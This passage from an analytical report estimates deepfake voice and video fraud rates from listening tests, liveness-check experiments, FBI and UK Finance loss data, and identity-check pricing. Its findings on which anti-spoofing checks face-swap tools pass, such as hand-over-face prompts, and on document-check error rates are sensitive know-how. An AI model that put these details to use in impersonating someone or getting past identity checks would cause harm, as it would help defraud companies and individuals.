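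Barrington and colleagues tested two separate groups of listeners using voice clones of 220 people. The first group, of 300 listeners, judged whether single clips were real, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The second group, of 304 listeners, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial. The typical listener in this group accepted a clone as the real speaker in 83.3% of pairs.

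*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test of the same kind, with 1,290 listeners and 124,876 judgments about the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker in only 59% of cases, but they also accepted two genuine recordings of one person as a match only 69% of the time. The low rate for clones therefore doesn't by itself show that they were much worse than those in the earlier test.

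A fairer comparison places the clone between the two extremes. If *C* is how often listeners accept a clone as the real speaker, *S* how often they match two genuine recordings of one person, and *D* how often they confuse two different people, then

share of the gap closed = (*C* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*)

A clone would score 100% if listeners treated it exactly like the real person, and zero if it sounded no more like the target than another person did.

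| | Same person (*S*) | Clone (*C*) | Different people (*D*) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 100% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 81% |
| Tang and Groh | 69% | 59% | 26% | 77% |

The two experiments produced similar results on this measure. The figures are only roughly comparable, because Barrington and colleagues report the result for the median listener, while Tang and Groh report the share of all answers. The two teams also used different commercial cloning systems, so the small difference between 81% and 77% is not evidence of a trend.

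Neither experiment settles how well people can detect a clone of someone they know well. In 78% of the judgments in Tang and Groh's experiment, the listener could not name the person. Earlier research suggests that people who know a voice are better at recognising it across recordings. This could help them notice a flaw in a clone, or it could help the impostor, because a friend readily attributes a strange sound to a cold or a bad line. Gohsen and colleagues mention one experiment in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly only 37% of the time.

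Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% on unscripted clips and 56.7% on scripted ones. The advice makes sense against text-to-speech, but it may work less well against live voice conversion, where the impostor is a real person who hesitates and improvises.

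### Swapped faces on a live call

Live face-swapping software finds the impostor's face in each video frame, generates the target's face with the same expression and angle, and blends it in. As with voices, faster generation lowers quality. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) compared two approaches in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*. Training a model of a particular face gave better results but needed at least 5,000 images of the target in varied conditions, which would be easy to collect for a film star but hard for a bank manager. The other approach needed only one photograph, but its results were worse at high resolution and it took 11 to 12 minutes to process a 10-minute video. The trained models produced better-looking fakes when the impostor resembled the target in skin tone, face shape and gender.

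Few tools combined the features needed to fool a live check. Of the 17 in the World Economic Forum's survey, five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also feed the altered video into an identity-checking system. The survey relied on the tools' documentation and did not test these capabilities.

Firc and colleagues tested two face-swapping tools against a system that prompted people to turn their heads, smile, cover part of the face, or combine such actions in random order. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which they appeared with someone else's face. The system missed two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

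The random actions made the fakes easier to detect. The detection software rated a fake session as more suspicious than a genuine one about 88% of the time when people held still, and 99% of the time across all the actions. But covering the face, which earlier research had found effective, made one tool's fakes harder to detect, lowering the figure from 91% with the person holding still to 84%. This may be because that tool has a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not test it with the feature off. A company that trains staff to ask callers to put a hand across their face could be relying on a check that newer software can pass.

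Attackers also typically took about one second longer to complete an action. Faster hardware could shrink that gap. The researchers left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, so the results cover only attacks completed within the time limit.

Kohler and colleagues looked for a different flaw. People in conversation look at and away from each other's faces in regular patterns, which face swaps reproduce imperfectly. Among 47 volunteers, software that compared each person's gaze with what was on their screen distinguished real faces from swapped ones with 82% accuracy. However, the researchers added the swaps to recordings of ordinary conversations, so no one in the videos was trying to deceive anyone.

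All these tests measured software, which examines every frame. A colleague looking at a small window on a laptop has much less information. Barrington and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on prerecorded video and report that human accuracy ranged from slightly above chance to more than 80%, depending on the videos. That range is too wide to be of much use in a forecast about business calls.

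### What a forecaster should track

| Measure | Recent value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by voice clones | 77% to 81% | Shows how nearly listeners treat a clone as the person |
| Fakes caught, together with real clips called fake | 71.2% and 35.9% | Either figure alone confuses ability with suspicion |
| Speech needed for a usable clone | Seconds for a rough copy, an hour for a careful one | Sets how many people an impostor can imitate |
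| Face-swapping tools that run live and can feed a check | 3 of 17 | Shows how widely the complete attack is available |
| Extra time a face swap needs to complete a random action | About 1 second | A shrinking gap would weaken one defence |
| Labour per completed scam conversation | Needs measuring | Sets how many calls a criminal group can make |

A forecaster should use the same real recordings in the listening tests each year and change only the clones. Otherwise, a change in the recordings can look like a change in how well the public tells real voices from clones, as it may have in the comparison with 2021. Repeating the tests over an ordinary phone line with people who know the speaker would be more useful than another large survey of strangers.

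The top row of the table also implies a limit on how much fraud better voice clones can add. If clones became perfect, acceptance would rise from 59% to 69% in Tang and Groh's test and from 83.3% to 100% in Barrington and colleagues' test. If a fraud fails whenever the victim thinks the voice is a stranger's, and everything else stays the same, perfect cloning would make successful frauds at most about 20% more common per attempt. The true figure may be lower, because a busy clerk listens less carefully than a volunteer who has just been asked to compare two voices.

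An attempt also faces several obstacles unrelated to the voice. The caller has to reach someone who can pay, know enough to be plausible, get past any callback, and move the money out before the bank stops it. Someone opening accounts under false names usually also has to disguise their device and network so that the bank doesn't link the applications. If callbacks stop nine frauds in ten, a perfect imitation of the voice doesn't lower that rate.

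One vendor's headline projection combines categories with very different growth rates. Security Management reports that Shufti, which sells identity checks, expects deepfake identity fraud to rise by 495% in 2026. Almost all of that increase comes from two categories. Shufti expects fake documents, which made up 11.9% of the 2025 total, to grow by 3,892%, and wholly invented faces, which made up 42.3%, to grow by about 73%. It expects live video fakes and face swaps, which made up 45.7%, to hardly grow.

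Fraud could still rise much faster than voice quality if the number of attempts does. In an invented example, a live impostor makes 10 calls a day and succeeds in one out of 50, while an automated caller makes 1,000 calls a day and succeeds in one out of 1,000. The automated caller commits five times as many frauds, even though its success rate is 20 times lower.

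## Estimating fraud rates from loss records

Automated callers could multiply the number of fraud attempts, but a company deciding whether to pay for a check needs to know what share of the requests it receives are fraudulent. Nobody publishes that figure for calls that imitate a colleague. Police, banks and software companies publish total cases and losses, so a forecaster has to estimate the rate from those.

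For one kind of request, in one country and one year, let

- *R* be the number of successful frauds on record,
- *r* the share of successful frauds that reach the record,
- *N* the number of requests of that kind, honest ones included,
- *s* the share of fraudulent requests that succeed despite existing checks.

Then

rate of successful fraud = *R* / (*rN*)

fraud rate = *R* / (*rsN*)

The break-even formula uses the fraud rate before any check, but loss records include only the frauds that got past whatever checks the victims had. Dividing the recorded rate by *s* accounts for the failed attempts.

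Card payments are one of the few areas with a published denominator for fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the trade body for British banks, shows that the number of defrauded cards roughly doubled, from 1.82 million in 2016 to 3.78 million in 2025, while losses fell by about a third, from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. The trend in card fraud therefore depends on the measure used. Phone and video calls have no such ratio of losses to total activity, so the forecaster has to supply *N*.

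### What the FBI's AI figure contains

The most direct count of AI-related fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. Of those complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, whether or not anyone had confirmed that the criminal used it. These AI-flagged complaints account for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total.

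| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | AI-flagged loss | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
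| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for tricking a business into sending money, usually by taking over or imitating an email account, though the category also includes scams that use phone calls and virtual meetings. Confidence fraud includes distress calls, in which someone imitates a relative in trouble. Victims lost about $5 million to these calls, but the FBI doesn't make clear whether all of those victims mentioned AI.

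The breakdown is incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so the 26 types should add up to the headline figures, but they total 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million. The FBI does not explain the missing 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million. Losses involving both AI and cryptocurrency also differ between tables, at $658.7 million in one and $741.6 million in another. The breakdown may come from an earlier or narrower set of complaints. Because of the missing losses, investment fraud makes up 71% of the headline loss but 79% of the loss assigned a crime type.

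Live imitation of someone the victim knows accounts for much less. Business email compromise and distress calls together come to about $35 million, or 4% of AI-flagged losses, and some of those losses involved only AI-written emails. A more generous estimate that counts all of the five smaller categories in the table (about $88 million) and the missing $94.8 million is still only about a fifth of the total.

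Investment fraud caused larger total losses than business email compromise because there were more cases. The average AI-flagged business email compromise cost $224,000, compared with $145,000 for investment fraud, but there were only 135 of them. Criminals running investment frauds can use AI to write thousands of conversations at once, or show one fake celebrity video to everyone who sees an advertisement. The victim doesn't need to recognise anyone's voice on a live call. Someone impersonating a particular executive has to prepare separately for each company.

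The count depends on how victims describe what happened, so it can be too low or too high. A clerk who never suspects a clone will report an ordinary fraud, and so will someone who suspects one but thinks the detail irrelevant. Victims of a fake "AI trading bot" will mention AI in their complaints even if the criminals used none. Someone fooled by a human mimic on a bad line may also wrongly assume that the voice was computer-generated.

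The FBI argues that many investment fraud victims do not realise how far AI was involved, because losses flagged as involving AI are so much smaller than total investment fraud losses of over $8 billion. The gap alone can't show this, because it would look the same if most of the criminals had not used AI.

A forecaster can allow for both errors. If *a* is the share of flagged complaints that really involved the technique in question, and *b* is the share of real cases that victims flag, then

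real cases = flagged cases × *a* / *b*

If 30% of the 135 flagged business email compromises really involved a cloned voice or face, and victims flagged 80% of all such cases, the true number of cases involving a clone would be about 51. If 90% involved a clone and victims flagged only 5% of such cases, it would be 2,430. Even that is only about a tenth of the 24,768 business email compromises that the FBI recorded. Both pairs of percentages are guesses, and the obvious way to improve them would be to read a random sample of the complaints.

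### Falling impersonation losses in Britain

UK Finance gets its figures from banks and classifies frauds by what the victim believed was happening, with no label for the use of AI. The figures below cover authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the payment themselves. Comparable data begin in 2020.

| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
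|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief-executive fraud | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 90.9 | 137.3 | 109.8 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| Redirected invoices and similar | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Investment fraud | 109.4 | 171.7 | 114.1 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| All authorised push payment fraud | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

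The foreword describes losses from chief-executive fraud, impersonation and redirected invoices as record lows, but losses from chief-executive fraud were lower in 2020. The number of chief-executive fraud cases did reach a low, falling from 461 in 2021 to 197 in 2025. A record doesn't mean much with only six years of data, and the pandemic affected the first two years.

Chief-executive fraud losses fell by 53% in 2025, as the number of cases fell by 29% and the average loss by 34%. With so few cases, one large fraud can change the average considerably. A single £6 million fraud in 2024 would account for nearly all the difference between the two years. The fall in police and bank impersonation is more convincing because it continued for four years and involved thousands of cases.

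These categories should include many of the frauds that voice cloning makes easier, and they shrank while cloning improved. Cloning could still have become more common within them. For example, if criminals used clones in 5% of chief-executive frauds in 2021 and 30% in 2025, cases involving a clone would have risen from 23 to 59 while the category shrank by more than half.

UK Finance also publishes a breakdown by where the fraud began, based on a subset of cases. Telecommunications accounted for 45% of losses in 2022 and 28% in 2025. If those shares hold for the national totals, telecommunications losses fell from about £218 million to £161 million. But the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%, or from about £19 million to £138 million. If at least half of the 2025 losses of unknown origin began with a call or text, telecommunications losses did not fall.

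In Britain, losses from criminals breaking into customers' telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice recognition software and partly to customers using telephone banking less. Such a fall would be surprising if voice clones were routinely getting past that software, but criminals may have followed customers to mobile apps, where cases rose by 21%.

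### Why American banks report a surge

American banks report a very different trend. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given to a US Senate committee, cites a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Across the 14 banks surveyed, identified bank-impersonation scams rose by 150% in 2025, to an average of 26,196 per bank. That implies about 10,500 per bank in 2024, and about 367,000 across all 14 in 2025. British banks recorded 6,016 cases of police and bank impersonation that year.

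The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so population can't explain a sixtyfold difference. Much of the gap probably comes from what the banks count. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money. Benda refers to "identified" scams, which could include failed attempts. Failed attempts are very common. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received over a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, and PaymentsJournal reports that about 80% of the people reporting had lost nothing.

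Fraud attempts can rise while losses fall. Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts one year and 250,000 the next, but better warnings cut their success rate from 5% to 1.5%. Attempts rise by 150%, but the number of victims falls from 5,000 to 3,750.

This doesn't explain everything, because American losses rose too. The FBI reports that among people over 60, losses to government impersonation rose from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025, and losses to business email compromise rose by 48% to $568 million. The two countries do seem to differ. British banks compare the payee's name with the account before a transfer and show warnings during payment. UK Finance considers these measures more effective against impersonation than against investment fraud. British rules also make banks reimburse many victims, which gives the banks a reason to stop these payments. Criminals facing those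 obstacles have good reason to switch to investment fraud, where the victim wants to pay the account and may ignore a warning.

None of this is much evidence about cloning. Customers have usually never spoken to anyone in their bank's fraud department, so a criminal who claims to be calling from there has no familiar voice to imitate. Faking the bank's phone number is more useful. Two banks in the survey found that 40% of calls that appeared to come from their own numbers were fake.

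In a cost forecast, the number of attempted frauds determines how many suspicious calls staff and customers handle, and so how much time they spend on checks. The number and size of successful frauds determine how much money a better check could save.

### News reports and vendors' percentages

Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) counts deepfake incidents that appeared in the news. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined three databases and found 2,430 incidents between January 2020 and September 2026. Of these, 768 involved fraud, with losses of $3.91 billion. The fraudsters first contacted victims by phone in 93 of these cases, which cost $181 million, and by video call in 25, which cost $363 million.

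These figures average about $1.9 million per phone case and $14.5 million per video case. The average AI-flagged complaint to the FBI involved about $40,000. Journalists choose cases that are large, strange or new, and few would write about a family that lost $800. One article may describe a single victim and another a whole criminal operation, so the incidents aren't comparable. The worldwide total for 2025 was 970 incidents, including those unrelated to fraud, whereas the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI that year.

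The trend in losses also depends on which periods are compared. Surfshark reports that losses rose by 55% in the 12 months to September 2026, to $2.24 billion, but more than half of that total came from the last quarter of 2025. Losses in the first three quarters of 2026 were about 23% lower than in the same months of 2025, at $972 million compared with $1.26 billion. Growth in the number of incidents slowed from 47% in the first quarter to 3% in the third. Fraud may have levelled off, or news outlets may be covering it less.

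News counts are still useful for showing that a technique exists and how much a bad case can cost. They can't provide a fraud rate, because nobody knows how many frauds went unreported or how many honest calls took place.

Companies that sell fraud detection tend to publish percentage increases. BioCatch, whose software monitors how bank customers behave online, reports a 130% rise in attempted impersonation scams at US financial institutions. Its staff also contributed a foreword to the UK Finance report, which gives a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions with over 100 million accounts. The number of confirmed authorised push payment frauds in Britain rose by 7% that year. Both British figures could be right, since one counts attempts and the other counts confirmed frauds. But a percentage increase can't be turned into a rate without the number of attempts or the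 number of sessions monitored. Some of the reported rise in attempts may also come from the software getting better at detecting them.

Small counts make percentages even less reliable. Netsafe's *Scammers switch tactics as bank impersonation scams surge* (2026) describes a rise in reports to New Zealand's online safety organisation from 21 in July to 46 in August, an increase of 119%. If the reports were independent, chance alone means the underlying increase could be anywhere from about 30% to 270%.

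### Whether the expected threat arrived

Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that researchers prepared for the wrong danger. Since about 2017 they had expected fake videos of public figures to swing elections and destroy trust in video evidence. Raza finds no documented case in which a fake video decided the result of the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Raza reports that the harms that grew were sexual images made without consent, cloned-voice calls to families and finance staff, and frauds built on emotional manipulation.

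Raza then compares these harms with what researchers studied. Of 438 papers on detecting deepfakes, 389 addressed a particular threat. Raza's keyword rules classed 276 of these (71%) as work on videos of public figures and 111 as work on audio, nearly all of which used finished recordings. None dealt mainly with detecting fakes during a live call. Raza wants research to match the harms more closely, partly through work on systems that could warn someone during a phone call.

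The evidence about elections supports Raza's narrow claim about video reasonably well. Raza accepts that later elections could differ and that audio fakes may have had more influence.

The evidence on voice fraud is much weaker. Raza cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" from fraud using synthetic media, and calls voice-clone scams the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported financial loss. But the FBI's AI-flagged total for 2025 was $893 million, mostly from investment fraud. Raza also says the FBI has flagged such complaints since 2022 and they have grown more than tenfold. But the FBI's three-year comparison for people over 60 lists the AI label as not captured in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 figures can't support a claim about growth.

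Raza can reasonably argue that voice fraud is hidden in the general total for business email compromise, which was $3.05 billion in 2025. If cloned voices or faces featured in a tenth of that, roughly the high estimate above, the hidden losses would be about $300 million. That would be a serious problem, but only about half the size of the AI-flagged investment losses.

The contrast between public figures and private voices is also overstated. Criminals did use fake videos of public figures on a large scale, though they used them to sell investments. Surfshark attributes $1.75 billion, or 45% of the losses in its collection, to investment scams of this kind. Detectors trained on celebrities' faces could be quite useful against such videos.

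Raza's "public-figure" category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes ten of the 13 widely used test collections, but Raza's descriptions mention celebrities or public figures for only two of the ten. Three others use actors. The 71% therefore mostly measures research on faces, and it's doubtful how much of that research was preparation for political deception.

Raza's paper supports the claim that criminals use cloned voices against families and finance staff, but it does not show how often they do so. A forecaster who took "in the billions" as the annual loss from cloned calls would start with a figure dozens of times larger than the FBI's $35 million for the nearest categories.

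### Losses that nobody reports

Most victims never contact the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults and found that 6% had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimates the total loss at $68 billion. Victims reported only 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, though 55% of victims told a bank.

The simplest correction divides the recorded number by the reporting rate. At 13%, this means multiplying the number of cases by about eight. Multiplying the money by eight would be a mistake, because people report large losses more often:

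| Size of loss | Share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement | Multiplier for cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% | 33 |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% | 9 |
| $2,000 or more | 20% | 5 |

Most of the money is in the bottom row. Victims in Gallup's survey lost a median of $500 but an average of $5,578. As one would expect, Gallup's total is only 4.3 times the $15.9 billion that victims reported to the FTC (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, The Spokesman-Review). The reporting rates are rough, since only 59 people in the survey said the scam had reached federal authorities. They also describe individuals, whereas companies may hide a loss to protect their reputation, or report it promptly because they have insurance.

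The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total by about seven. It appears to use the same multiplier for AI-enabled fraud, turning $893 million into $6.3 billion. But victims probably don't report a $200,000 company loss, a $5,000 distress call and a $60 shopping fraud at the same rate. The multiplier doesn't fix the flagging problem either, because it scales up the complaints about fake trading bots too.

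Official estimates vary even more widely. People over 60 reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* reports that the FTC estimates their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, or about four to 34 times the reported amount. Losses above $100,000 made up about 68% of the reported money, so the true total depends heavily on how many losses of that size went unreported.

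A reporting rate can be ambiguous. GASA, an anti-scam organisation, surveyed 3,110 adults for *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), which puts the share who lost money or data at 9%, "with only 4% reporting the incident to authorities". Nearly half of the victims made a report if the 4% refers to all adults, but only one in 25 did if it refers to victims.

Better official figures may not come soon. GAO recommended that federal agencies agree on a definition of scams and produce a government-wide estimate, and the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

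### When one case exceeds a year's total

Raza describes a case in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fabricated colleagues. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £19 million, more than UK Finance recorded for all chief-executive fraud in any year since 2020. Fideuram lost €95 million to a cloned voice, which exceeds the British total of £60 million for all six years combined.

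The Arup loss is larger than any annual total in the British table, so the table can't include it. UK Finance covers only payments that customers authorise in the UK and that its members report, so its figures would miss a loss by a British company's overseas office. The American figures have similar gaps. US prosecutors allege that a group imitated chief executives and took $129 million worldwide in about 20 months, more than four times the FBI's AI-flagged total for business email compromise in 2025.

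Adding one Arup-sized loss to the 197 British cases in 2025 would raise the number of cases by only 0.5%, but it would raise the total loss from £5.6 million to about £24.8 million and the average from £28,000 to £125,000. A forecaster's conclusion about how much fraud had grown would therefore depend heavily on whether they looked at the money lost or the number of cases.

It helps to estimate rare, large losses separately from routine ones. An Arup-sized fraud in Britain once every ten years would add about £1.9 million a year to the expected loss, equal to a third of the amount recorded in 2025, but would not appear in the records in nine years out of ten.

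Six years without a large fraud don't rule out a much higher frequency. If large frauds occur independently at a constant average rate, a rate of one every two years would still produce six empty years about 5% of the time. At that rate, large frauds would add £9.6 million a year, making the expected annual loss about £15 million instead of £5.6 million. The rate may also be rising as imitation improves, and six years of records may be too few to show the increase.

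### A worked example

Counting cases avoids most of the trouble with extreme losses, because even the largest fraud adds only one to *R*. The example below estimates the fraud rate for requests, seemingly from a senior colleague, that a British company pay a new or changed account.

The closest published category is chief-executive fraud on business accounts, of which UK Finance recorded 171 cases in 2025. UK Finance says the usual method is email, so *N* has to include requests by email as well as by phone.

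No source gives *N*. Suppose that 250,000 companies are large enough for someone other than the boss to make payments, and that each receives 40 such requests a year. That makes 10 million. The other inputs are also partly guesswork:

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frauds (*R*) | 171 | – | UK Finance |
| Share recorded (*r*) | 50% | 30% to 80% | Assumption; 55% of Gallup's victims told a bank |
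| Requests (*N*) | 10 million | 2.5 to 40 million | Assumption |
| Share of attempts that succeed (*s*) | 10% | 3% to 30% | Assumption; about 20% of people reporting imposter scams to the FTC lost money |

The true value of *s* is probably below the FTC's 20%, because people who lose money have more reason to report than people who hang up. The range goes higher to allow for carefully targeted frauds.

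The rate of successful fraud is 171 / (0.5 × 10 million), or about one request in 29,000. Dividing by *s* gives a fraud rate of about one in 2,900.

Taking the worst value of every input at once would exaggerate the uncertainty, since the errors are unlikely all to point the same way. If they are independent, the forecaster can express each range as a factor, such as "four times either way" for *N*, then take the logarithms, square them, add them up, and take the square root. Turning the result back into a factor gives about 4.3 for the rate of successful fraud and 6.2 for the fraud rate:

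| | Estimate | Range | Break-even loss for a $6 callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of successful fraud | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 126,000 to 1 in 6,800 | $195,000 ($45,000 to $840,000) |
| Fraud rate before any check | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 470 | $19,500 ($3,100 to $121,000) |

The last column uses the same illustrative callback as before, which stops 90% of frauds and causes no false alarms. The top row applies to a company with typical protections that is thinking of adding a callback, because its existing checks already stop most attempts. The bottom row applies to a company with no other protection, or to one that is thinking of dropping all its checks because it rarely loses money.

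These losses exclude recovered money. Victims of chief-executive fraud recovered 20% of their money in 2025, so the $195,000 loss corresponds to an original payment of about $244,000.

The rate for phone calls alone could be quite different. If 10% of fraudulent requests came by phone but only 2% of all requests did, a phone request would be five times as likely to be fraudulent as the average request, and the break-even values would fall by four fifths. UK Finance doesn't publish the first percentage, and companies rarely record the second.

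The largest source of error is *N*, which companies could measure. If a few hundred companies counted these requests for a month and estimated *N* to within about 30%, the uncertainty in the rate of successful fraud would shrink from a factor of 4.3 to about 1.7. Knowing the reporting rate exactly would only reduce it to a factor of 4.

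## Pricing the checks: fees, time and errors

Besides its fraud rate, a company applying the break-even rule needs to know what a check costs, how many genuine people the check turns away, and what each wrongful rejection costs. Private vendors often keep their prices secret. When GAO audited the identity checks that US government agencies buy, all four private vendors refused to disclose theirs, citing business sensitivity. Public services publish more, and the best-documented prices are those of Login.gov, the sign-in and identity-proofing service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for US government websites.

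The table mixes published figures with rough guesses, which are marked "assumed". Staff time costs $36 an hour, as in the callback example. A dash marks a figure that an organisation would have to get from a supplier or its own records.

| Check | Fee | Time | Genuine people it turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions | – | 45 seconds of an agent's time, or 45 cents (assumed) | – |
| Texted code | 2.4p to 5p a message before VAT (UK, 2026) | 30 seconds for the customer (assumed) | – |
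| Voiceprint | – | 5 seconds of speech once enrolled (assumed) | – |
| Document and selfie | $3 in the first year, $1 in each of the next four (Login.gov, from July 2024) | 2 to 23 seconds for the liveness check alone (tests reported in 2026) | 10.5% to 15.8% for four products, 53.1% for a fifth (2023–24) |
| Automated deepfake detection | – | 0.02 to 5.7 seconds of computing per clip (October 2026) | 0.1% to 53.7% of genuine clips (October 2026) |
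| Passkey | None per use, apart from running the sign-in system | 5 seconds for the customer (assumed) | – |
| Government digital identity, returning user | 8.6 to 10 cents per active user per month (Login.gov, from July 2024) | Depends on the sign-in method | – |
| Attendance in person | – | 5 minutes of a clerk's time, or $3, and an hour for the customer (assumed) | – |

The Login.gov figures are probably too high for a forecast that starts in 2027. GSA lowered the prices again on 1 July 2026 and sent the new ones to its agency customers, according to Login.gov's *Lower pricing effective in July*.

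### Codes, questions and voiceprints

The price of a texted code depends heavily on the seller. GOV.UK Notify, which sends messages for British public bodies, charges 2.4p plus VAT beyond a free allowance, according to its *Text message pricing*. BT (2026) lists 3.5p for public-sector customers. Redbox's *SMS Price Change* announces a rise from 4p to 5p in September 2026 because Redbox's supplier raised its prices.

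These differences hardly matter if a member of staff has to wait while the customer finds the code. Thirty seconds of a call centre agent's time costs 30 cents, about ten times as much as the cheapest message. Failed messages cost more still, since a five-minute call to the help line about a missing code costs $3, as much as about a hundred messages. GOV.UK Notify's *Text message delivery problems* (2026) records a fault on 29 June that delayed or blocked texts for at least an hour and a half.

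Texted codes also have a security weakness, because a fake website can ask for the code and pass it straight to the real one. The FIDO Alliance's *Banking's Authentication Problem Has Changed* makes this argument for passkeys. The alliance is the industry body that promotes them, but its argument is sound because a passkey works only with the site it was created for, so the customer has nothing to read out to a fraudster.

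Nearly all the cost of security questions comes from the time they take. If a voiceprint replaces 45 seconds of questions, it saves a bank up to 45 cents a call. A bank that takes 10 million such calls a year would spend up to $4.5 million more a year if it went back from voiceprints to questions, and NIST accepts neither method.

### How often document checks fail honest people

Remote proofing usually asks the applicant to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products on 3,991 people, who used their own phones at home or elsewhere. GSA recruited them between August 2023 and April 2024, and each person tried the products in random order. The products rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of these genuine applicants.

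Real customers might do better than the participants, who never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a blurry photograph. But they could also do worse, because the figures leave out people who gave up partway. The average also doesn't show differences between groups. One product rejected Black participants, and people with darker skin, more often than chance would explain.

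Rates are this high partly because a remote check has several steps, and an honest applicant has to pass all of them. If three steps each reject 4% of genuine people and the failures are independent, together they reject 11.5%.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested each step of an identity check separately and found that checking the document was the weakest. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of seven systems rejected too many genuine documents and five accepted too many fakes. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

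Liveness checks did better. A passive check analyses the picture while the person looks at the camera, and an active one asks the person to do something, such as turn their head. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the best passive system rejected under 0.5% of genuine people, accepted 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. It was the only one of the 12 passive systems to meet the target for stopping attacks. An active system from Idemia rejected 4.8% of genuine people, accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds. Another, from Identy.io, stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine people. It was the fastest active system, at just under 18.1 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. All these systems were tested against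 attacks presented to a camera, so the results are weak evidence of how well they stop injection attacks.

A rejected applicant usually needs help from a person, and that belongs in the price. If *a* is the automated fee, *q* the share of applicants who fail, and *h* the cost of helping one of them, then

average cost per applicant = *a* + *qh*

If each check carries a $3 fee and each failure leads to a ten-minute staff review costing $6, a 15% failure rate makes the average cost $3.90 per check. At the worst product's failure rate of 53.1%, the average rises to $6.19, of which $3.19 is staff cost, more than the fee itself.

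### Which costs fall with scale

Large buyers pay less per check mainly because they spread fixed costs over more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs only about 200 identity checks a year. GAO reports that the agency paid Experian, a credit-reporting company, $58,000 in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, or about $72 a check if the contract covered all four years and more if it didn't. This was still a sensible purchase, because Login.gov's 2021 pay-per-use pricing included a platform fee of $50,000 a year for identity proofing, or $250 a check at that volume. For an agency with a million users, the same fee would have been 5 cents per user.

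Devices and reusable credentials help by replacing expensive checks with cheap ones. Login.gov repeats full proofing only every five years unless it suspects fraud, and one account works at many agencies. Its *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026) lists more than 180 million accounts and 500 million sign-ins a year, or fewer than three per account. Without a reusable account, many users would have to photograph their driving licence again at each agency.

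The number of users will probably keep growing. The White House has told agencies to use Login.gov for public-facing websites, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026). If the price per user fell by 40%, a 67% increase in users would be enough to return total spending to its original level.

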